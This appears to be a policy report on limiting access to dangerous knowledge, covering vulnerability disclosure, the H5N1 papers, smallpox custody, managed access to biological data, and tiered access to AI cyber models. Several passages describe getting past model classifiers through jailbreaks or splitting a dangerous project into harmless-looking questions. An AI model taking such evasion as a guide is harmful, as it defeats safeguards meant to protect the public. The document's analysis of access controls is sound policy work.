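In June 2017 Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that could let one program read another's data. MacRumors (2018) reports that the team set its usual 90-day deadline. The team later extended the deadline because the fixes were complex, and the flaws stayed under embargo for 216 days. The extension was one of ten exceptions the team had made in about 2,100 cases.

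Chip companies needed help from operating system makers and cloud companies to fix the flaws, so Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon all knew about them before the public did. According to an article reposted by techyes, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel also told a few customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

Nobody told the US government about Meltdown and Spectre before the flaws became public. SecurityWeek found that neither CERT nor US-CERT, the federal agency that issues national warnings, had advance notice. According to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Intel defended this by saying that it had told only companies that could help to protect users, and that the authorities couldn't have helped.

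Telling only those who can help is a sensible way to limit leaks, but Intel interpreted "help" too narrowly. A warning agency like CERT can't rewrite an operating system, but it has to tell everyone else what to do on the day the news breaks. CERT's first advice was that only a new processor would fully remove the flaw, which was of little use to most people. The embargo also failed by Intel's own standard, because some developers who could have worked on a fix were left out or told late. Those of OpenBSD, a small operating system known for its security, got no warning, and those of FreeBSD heard only in late December.

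TechRadar's *US lawmakers grill Intel and company over the handling of Meltdown* says the companies had planned to publish on 9 January 2018. They had to publish on 3 January, after the news site The Register described the problem. This could happen without any recipient leaking the secret, because Linux developers work in public, and outsiders had noticed them rushing through a large, poorly explained change to how the system protects its memory. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, and an embargo that includes open-source projects has to end soon after they start work.

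In July 2018, the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* recorded lawmakers' continuing concerns about how the industry coordinates such cases.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft regularly gives details of flaws in its software to security firms that can't fix them. The firms get the details through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, shortly before the patches come out. They use this information to update their own products to recognise attacks, which protects customers who are slow to install a patch. The Wire China (2025) counted around 100 partners in the program, at least 19 of them Chinese.

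Microsoft has confirmed one breach of the programme's secrecy. In March 2012, code that exploited a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. That May, Microsoft removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme, saying the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement.

Details of a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within an organisation, may have leaked in 2025. A researcher demonstrated the flaw that May at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but ProPublica reports that, by Microsoft's own account, Chinese hackers were attacking SharePoint as early as 7 July. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, this was only hours after some of Microsoft's partners had received the details, and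 Microsoft began to investigate whether one of them had passed them on.

The timing is suspicious, since nobody could have learned of the flaw on 7 July by studying a patch that came out on 8 July. But the hackers could have found it themselves, or learned of it some other way in the two months after the contest. The later attacks are weaker evidence of a leak, because the first patch was incomplete and, once it was public, anyone could study it and look for a way around it. China has denied involvement.

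In August 2025 Microsoft reportedly stopped giving exploit code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, says these partners now get only general written descriptions. Windows Central took the change as a sign that Microsoft had found leaks, but Microsoft could have made the change because it couldn't rule out a leak.

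The new limit depends on a country's laws, not on what a particular firm has done. That makes it easy to apply but leaves honest Chinese firms less able to protect their customers. It may also fit the Chinese law poorly, because the 48-hour reporting duty covers flaws in a company's own products and wouldn't obviously oblige a security firm to report a flaw in Microsoft's. Since a skilled attacker can work from a description, the limit probably delays a leaker's customers without stopping them.

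### Europe's duty to report

The European Union now requires makers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities about some flaws before a patch exists. Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required them to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams through a single platform that ENISA runs.

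In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies or criminals could steal and which the agencies themselves could use for surveillance.

The EU addresses this mostly through rules. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the agency must secure the platform and protect what companies submit, and that a regulation from December 2025 sets out when authorities may delay passing a report on. The duty to report is also much narrower than China's, since it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Intel, for example, wouldn't have had to report Spectre and Meltdown, because nobody was known to be exploiting them.

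These limits make the store smaller, but it would still be very valuable to a thief, because attackers have already used every flaw in it successfully and many will have no patch for days or weeks. Delaying onward sharing keeps a report from spreading to more agencies, but doesn't protect it from a break-in at the first one. On the other hand, at least one group of attackers already has each flaw, so keeping it from the authorities wouldn't keep it secret, and an early warning could help other victims notice an attack.

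There is little experience to judge by yet. cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026) reported that the platform wasn't running in late June. SIQ's *Reminder* (2026) reported that the address for submitting reports was still unpublished on 19 August. The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, so companies had no time to practise on the live system.

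### Why deadlines are getting shorter

In November 2026 Project Zero decided that 90 days was too long to wait before publishing a flaw. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The extra 30 days the team used to wait after a patch therefore protected users very little. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that the team now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists, so a maker that patches on day 83 no longer gets another month. The deadline will shorten to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

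Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure timeline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027.

A shorter deadline gives others less time to find the same flaw. By a rough calculation from the rate of rediscovery that *Taking Stock* found for Android, someone else would find about 20 per cent of flaws within 90 days, but only 7 per cent within 30. AI has presumably raised both figures since then.

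Makers may also be able to work faster than they do. Of the 298 flaws that missed Project Zero's 90-day deadline after it introduced the grace period, makers fixed 238 within the 14 extra days. Some makers were waiting for a scheduled monthly update, but the pattern suggests that many aim for whatever date they are given.

The hardest cases involve products that pass through several companies. When a chip maker fixes a flaw in its driver, each phone maker still has to add the fix to its own software and send it to users. To try to speed this up, Project Zero announces within about a week which product has a flaw, without saying what the flaw is, so that phone makers know to ask about it (Willis, 2025). A 30-day deadline gives these companies, which have to work one after another, a third of the time they used to have.

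Some open-source developers doubt that secrecy is still worth the trouble. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes an April 2026 exchange in which Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to treat every flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. This would save a volunteer project a lot of work and let users start protecting themselves at once. It would also give attackers the details on the first day, including those of any flaws they wouldn't otherwise have found for months.

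## Can dangerous biological results be shared with vetted scientists only?

Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than patching software, so a dangerous biological result can stay dangerous for years. The scientists who might use it to prepare a defence work in many laboratories and health agencies around the world. In December 2011 the US government tried to share the details of two influenza experiments with only those scientists, but it gave up within four months.

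### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. It rarely infects them and hardly ever spreads between people, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nobody knew whether the virus could become contagious among mammals. In 2006 a panel of experts advising the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments to find out, and the NIH then funded two groups to do them, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

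Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. By 2011 each group had made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The NIH learned only after the papers were submitted that the results it had paid for might help somebody make a weapon.

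The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both papers. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and details needed to repeat the work. Its members explained their reasons in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position with that of physicists in the 1940s. The government agreed and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

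The advice wasn't binding, but Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to cut its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the editors of both journals wanted to know how the access system would work before they decided. No such system existed. The security scholar John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need to build one.

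### Why nobody built the channel

The first obstacle was export law. American rules exempt basic research from export controls as long as scientists share the results openly. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to share the details only with vetted scientists, they lost this exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied. They then needed a licence to share the details with many of those scientists, since under the American rules even telling a foreign colleague in the same laboratory can count as an export. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that when the board met again in March 2012, foreign experts could read the papers only after both governments had issued licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies.

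The second obstacle was a 2011 international agreement under which countries where the virus circulates share samples and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. Both groups had received their samples through a WHO network that depends on those countries. If the United States had withheld the results from those countries, they might have stopped sending samples, and everyone would have known less about how the virus was changing.

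Nobody had settled the practical questions either. The Congressional Research Service lists several, including who would store the details, who would judge applicants, and what would happen to a recipient who passed the details on or published new work based on them.

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the two papers, including the researchers and representatives of countries with H5N1. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and agreed that publishing shortened versions was "not viable". They doubted that anyone could send the details to so many scattered groups and keep them confidential. Some pointed out that the methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

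That last point is weaker than it looks. If knowledgeable scientists could fill in the gaps, so could many of the public health laboratories that supposedly needed the full papers, and cutting the details would still have hindered people with less skill. The confidentiality objection is harder to answer, because a useful list of recipients would have included thousands of people.

### The board changes its mind

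In March officials told the board that the papers couldn't be shared with only some people, according to Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who spoke to GBH. That seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications.

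NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the changes described in Fouchier's revised paper did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would immediately help someone planning an attack.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped health agencies could get early warning of a pandemic by looking for the same changes in wild viruses. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread. Kawaoka thought looking for dangerous traits was more important than looking for particular genetic changes, which partly supports the minority. The most useful finding for governments deciding whether to stockpile vaccine was that H5N1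 could become contagious among mammals at all, and they would have learned that from the shortened papers.

The majority's strongest argument was that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely, and that other countries might have seen the cuts as the United States keeping useful results to itself.

Kawaoka put the reversal down to a better understanding of the public health value of the work, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The board didn't say how much weight it gave each reason. But the lack of a channel probably mattered a lot, because both the majority and the minority still wanted the government to build one for future papers. Michael Osterholm, who dissented, wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in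 Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.)

Even then, the Dutch government didn't lift its export controls, and in April Fouchier had to apologise to a meeting in London for being unable to discuss his work in detail. The Dutch later granted a licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors said that in future they would not consider cutting key details from papers or limiting access to chosen recipients, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for doing so.

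### A toxin that nobody else could test

In 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They had found it in bacteria from a baby with botulism, and none of the standard antitoxins neutralised it when tested separately. They published the discovery but kept the toxin's genetic sequence out of the public database. Scientific American reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once somebody had made an antitoxin.

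This was a better plan than the one for H5N1 because it set a condition for ending the secrecy. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years to receive the bacteria, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). When its scientists tested the toxin, they found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked against it. The supposed new type was a hybrid of two known ones, and an existing antitoxin for one of them could neutralise it. The scientists then judged the sequence safe enough to release, CIDRAP reported.

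The Californian researchers may have been right to be cautious, since their own tests suggested the toxin had no treatment, but they left that claim unchecked for too long. No border or export law prevented them from sending the material to the CDC in Atlanta. If the toxin had been as dangerous as they feared, the CDC, which supplies antitoxin in an emergency, would have spent two years unsure whether it had one that worked. Anyone who withholds a biological result because it seems dangerous should immediately send the material to at least one independent laboratory for testing.

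### Forty years of guarding smallpox

Smallpox is the longest test of letting only a few approved holders keep something dangerous. After the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980, the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an authorised repository. Only the CDC in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia, may now hold the live virus. WHO teams inspect both about every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research.

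Letting the United States and Russia keep the last samples of smallpox virus was meant to be temporary. WHO advisers recommended destroying them by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly later set a deadline of June 1999, extended it to 2002, and then stopped setting firm dates. Scientists who want to keep the virus say they need it to test drugs and vaccines, and they can point to tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that the United States approved in 2018. Those who want the virus destroyed reply that an outbreak could start from the repositories. Both countries have resisted destroying their samples.

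One of the custodians also seems to have betrayed the arrangement early on. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced tonnes of smallpox virus. WHO inspectors check safety at the official repositories, so they couldn't have discovered a secret weapons plant elsewhere.

In July 2014, workers clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox that apparently dated from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in two of the six vials. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox from either official repository, which is a real achievement, but the official list of places holding the virus was wrong for more than 30 years because it left out these forgotten samples.

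### Vetting people who want data and AI models

Locking up virus samples also protects less than it used to, because scientists can now build some viruses from a genetic sequence. Recent proposals therefore focus on data and on specialised AI models trained on it.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open. The top level covers data about altered viruses that are more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than their natural relatives. Scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system, where they could run their own programs but take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not to train large AI models.

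There is some evidence that withholding data works. The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 left out certain viral data during training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But Evo 2 improved when researchers gave it some data of the kind left out. Anyone who can download a model and obtain the data could do the same, so leaving data out of an open-weight model is not enough if the data is public. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore focus on new data. They concede that their levels would need revising if models could learn the dangerous skills from ordinary sequences, many of which are already public.

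*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), applies a similar idea to AI models. It proposes stricter checks for riskier models, and for users who want to download a model instead of using it on the developer's servers.

| Risk level of the model | What a user must show to download it | What a user must show to use it remotely |
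|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 (low) | A link to a relevant institution or group | Nothing |
| 3 (medium) | Also a confirmed identity, scientific background and a reason | A link to a relevant institution or group |
| 4 (high) | Also a specific project that needs the model | Also a confirmed identity, scientific background and a reason |

The developer, or a platform acting for it, would check applicants. For level 2, it might look at an institutional email address. For level 4, it might read grant documents and contact a colleague of the applicant. Companies that make DNA to order often go further for their riskiest orders and ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

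These checks would stop impostors and many amateurs, but not a real scientist with bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins would have passed every check in the table. Remote use is safer than a download if a vetted scientist has bad intentions.

Checks like these also tend to favour scientists at well-known institutions in rich countries. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the decisions instead of an automated system. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, is planning managed access to its own data and AI tools, and wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. Fixed criteria are easier to defend to a rejected applicant in another country, but they make it easier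 for a dishonest applicant to prepare. Whoever runs the system also has to be acceptable abroad, since foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. Some researchers also fear losing their funding if they reveal what they study.

Schemes with light checks already work on a large scale. GISAID, a database of influenza and other viral genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Strict vetting is still rare and done on a small scale. One American national laboratory lets only federal agencies request results from its epidemic model. Its staff run the model themselves and brief the agency on the results, but the computing required limits how often they can do this. In early 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was still planning a platform to demonstrate managed access. OpenAI gives selected life-science institutions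 fuller answers from its general-purpose models through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

A channel that opened in October 2025 is the closest thing to what the H5N1 board wanted. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere had tested whether AI-designed proteins could get past the screening that DNA companies use, and some of their data and code could have helped people evade that screening. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists can apply for this material through IBBIS, an international biosecurity non-profit, by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request. *Science*, which had supported such a system in 2012, published the study.

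The researchers designed this channel while preparing their paper, so *Science* never had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They also put an international body in charge of it instead of one government. But it covers only one study's material, and the next group with a dangerous result may lack the time, money or desire to build its own. Organisations that Carter and Butchello studied were still worried about legal liability, export controls and the cost of checking users.

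## How do AI companies decide who may use a restricted model?

AI companies already have what biologists struggled to build, a channel for sharing with vetted people, because most of their customers log in to models that run on the companies' own servers. OpenAI didn't yet sell access this way in February 2019. It worried that people would use its text generator GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. In November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model, which anyone could then keep. Under structured access, which Shevlane described in 2022, a developer can instead cut users off, but it must first decide whom to let in.

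### Invitations to Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first gave access by invitation. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The company did not plan to release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared such a model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

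Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, so cost was unlikely to keep members from using the model. The announcement included application instructions only for open-source maintainers.

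In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included more organisations from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

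Choosing recipients by reach makes sense when they can fix the danger, since one repair by a widely used supplier protects everyone who depends on it. But reach measures how much damage an attack on an organisation would do, not how well the organisation would use or guard the model. A water company, for example, can serve millions of people with a very small security team. Anthropic's answer was to make each new member meet its security requirements before getting access, but its announcement didn't list them.

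Reach may not explain every choice either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA also received access. Neither mainly makes software, though both advise many governments and have large networks to defend.

### One model with two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training on its answers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing's members got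 the model without the cybersecurity classifiers.

An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview had to gain access to the model, but with Fable they only have to get past the classifiers. A good enough jailbreak would therefore give any customer what approved users have. Anthropic said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

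A week before the release, Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the Glasswing expansion that it had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it said its safeguards were now robust enough. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the company had accepted less precise safeguards for the time being. Fable's classifiers also caught harmless requests, and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

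Anthropic planned a separate version for selected biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Being approved for it would therefore not help a virologist write exploits.

This is close to a proposal in Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). A question about how a virus enters cells might come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack, and the wording often doesn't show which. Without information about the user, a model's safeguards refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. Wybitul suggests sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and giving the answers in each category only to users whose verified credentials match it. A member of the public could still ask about ordinary biology, and a verified virologist could get a full answer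 about how the virus enters cells.

The proposal depends on sorting answers correctly, which is difficult if a user splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Wybitul also worries that a separate classifier may be too weak to interpret a stronger model's answers, and suggests building the classifier into the model. Even perfect sorting would not prevent misuse by people with real credentials, such as Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

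Anthropic has opened access to biologists slowly. In June a US export directive briefly forced it to suspend Fable and Mythos. In August Anthropic was still limiting biologists to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos to 1 September. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos then, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and life scientists can now apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

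Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* doesn't say what a successful biology applicant has to show. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The last requirement would let OpenAI reject a shell company that applies to study influenza, but it wouldn't help identify a dishonest influenza researcher.

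### Applying for Mythos

In October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for access to Mythos through a programme that had previously covered only its less restricted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which all now include Mythos 5.2 but differ in what the safeguards allow.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
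|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

To get Defense Access, an independent researcher needs a paid plan, government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Eight months after announcing a model for about 50 organisations, Anthropic was aiming to approve individuals for a stronger one within two days.

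Red Team Access requires evidence of skill. A company's own testing team must show that the company runs a real security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report. An established testing firm needs only one credential from a list, which includes a recent public credit for reporting a software flaw. Such a credit used to be fairly good evidence of skill, but AI models now make these flaws much easier to find. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

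Applicants for the top two tiers also attest that they do background checks, use only devices the organisation controls and limit outgoing network connections. Anthropic's systems can enforce a few of the programme's security rules, such as how long an access key lasts, but the company seems to rely on the applicant's word for background checks.

Glasswing's members are moving to Specialized Access without a new review for current models. If all 200 or so moved and each were limited to 25 users, up to about 5,000 people would have access through them.

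Anthropic says it also weighs an applicant's local legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel an approved organisation to share its access. China's 48-hour reporting rule shows why a company might worry about this, though Anthropic doesn't name any country. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use. A firm like Trenchant, which sold exploits to governments, would presumably face more scrutiny than a hospital.

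Some customers can get results from Mythos 5 without being approved to use the model. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and suggests repairs. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products. The customer receives a list of flaws or a patch, but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users get only specific outputs.

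A list of a program's flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anybody can copy an open-source program into a private repository. A dishonest customer could try to have the model find flaws in software that other people run, then write the exploits some other way. Anthropic says it has measures to prevent abuse, but to stop this it would have to recognise that the code belonged to somebody else's project.

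### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI built its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (later renamed Daybreak), around verifying applicants. Approved users mainly get fewer refusals. In May 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals for approved defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

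OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber on a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect the flaw instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to use the flaw to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the live site and tested the tool on the practice server.

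By late November the programme had two main tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. An individual goes through the following steps, based on OpenAI's help pages:

1. The applicant needs to be an adult with an eligible paid plan, in a region where OpenAI offers the programme.
2. The applicant turns on stronger account security and registers a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet this requirement.
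3. The applicant verifies their identity.
4. OpenAI reviews the application. It considers identity, risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.
5. If OpenAI approves, the user gets Blue. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they go through a separate review. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval.
6. The user turns Daybreak on for a request. It is off by default, so an approved user who forgets will get the ordinary refusals.

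The physical key makes it much harder for a thief to use an approved account with a stolen password. It doesn't stop the owner from misusing the account. OpenAI can withdraw approval if the owner removes the key, and putting it back doesn't restore access automatically.

Even after these checks, OpenAI can't verify some important facts. In the React example, the user gives the address of a website but no proof of permission to attack it, which OpenAI's rules require. The company can't confirm permission from the request, so it can only rely on what it knows about the user and watch for suspicious patterns.

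OpenAI also can't easily tell who is making a request when an approved company builds the model into a product for customers. Daybreak therefore covers only internal work, and a company that wants to serve customers must use a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model for clients, and for some products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

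Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, which means the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to spot an attack spread over many requests. Daybreak approval doesn't include such an agreement. OpenAI requires customers that already have one to set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

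Anthropic normally keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days. It has excluded most customers who use its models through Amazon's Bedrock service from the verification programme, because Bedrock doesn't yet allow human review of requests that automated checks have flagged. Anthropic is preparing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers and, by default, leaves human review to the customer. This is better for privacy, but if the customer's security team is misusing the model, the same people may be responsible for reviewing the flagged requests.

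### One malware sample at each tier

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds a suspicious program on a server and asks an AI model what it does. A good analysis would show how the program hides, what it steals and how to remove it, but could also help somebody build a better version.

Without approval, the analyst gets OpenAI's standard safeguards, which may block the request or pass it to another model. With Blue, the analyst gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends the tier for malware analysis, among other uses. But Blue makes no difference on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the analyst has to use Sol or get the hospital to apply for Red, which reduces refusals on Astra and also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber would need the further approval.

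Anthropic's classifiers may also interrupt an unapproved user who is analyzing malware. Defense Access is meant to allow this work, even on Mythos 5.2. An approved individual can therefore use Anthropic's most capable model for a task that OpenAI would still limit on Astra. With Red Team Access, the hospital's testers could also build a tool that imitates the malware and try it on the hospital's own network. Specialized Access would add little, since it is for teams that need to attack systems such as a power grid's controls.

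Approval doesn't guarantee an answer at any tier. Both companies warn that their safeguards will still block some legitimate work. At every tier, Anthropic also forbids requests that state malicious intent, but a criminal with an approved account would hide that intent by saying that the malware came from their own server.

### A few invited members or many verified users

*Asymmetry by Design*, a report on differential access by Shaun Ee and colleagues, describes three approaches for AI developers. Under Promote Access, the developer makes a lower-risk capability widely available and helps defenders use it. Under Manage Access, it gives a riskier capability only to users who meet certain conditions. Under Deny by Default, it withholds the riskiest capabilities from everyone except a few trusted defenders. The choice depends on what the model can do and on the defenders' roles and skills.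 Ee and colleagues want defenders to get priority under all three approaches.

Glasswing began as Deny by Default, while Daybreak and Anthropic's verification programme are forms of Manage Access. A capability can move between the approaches within months. In April Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use a Mythos-class model to find flaws. From September anyone could use Fable 5.1 to find them, though the company still redirected requests to write exploits. Widening access this quickly suits a capability that other developers will soon match, as Anthropic expected them to do within 6 to 12 months, but it would be a mistake for one that stays dangerous after it spreads.

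An invited group is easier to check carefully, and its members usually have a reputation to lose. Apple, for example, is unlikely to use a model to steal from banks, and it is very good at fixing its own software. But an AI company can invite only organisations it has heard of, so it might never invite a volunteer who maintains an obscure program used in thousands of products.

Verified access reaches more of these people, but some dishonest applicants will get through. If one in 2,000 approved users had bad intentions, a company that approved 20,000 would have let in ten such people. A company that uses verified access therefore has to rely more on monitoring and on limiting most users to the lower tiers.

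Neither approach tests intent directly. With Glasswing, Anthropic mostly inferred it from an organisation's position, since makers of widely used software have an obvious reason to want its flaws fixed. In their verification programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI look at the applicant's identity and stated purpose, and Anthropic also considers the applicant's customers. Identity checks may deter criminals who fear being traced, but they wouldn't have stopped an insider like Trenchant's Peter Williams.

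The companies check competence more thoroughly at the higher tiers. Anthropic asks for certificates, reports or public work before it lets a team write exploits, and OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities. Neither company lists a skills test for individuals in the lowest tier. An inexperienced user could break a working system or leave a new exploit on a poorly protected computer, and the account-security rules deal with only part of that risk. Omitting a test would be reasonable if inexperience only made defenders less effective.

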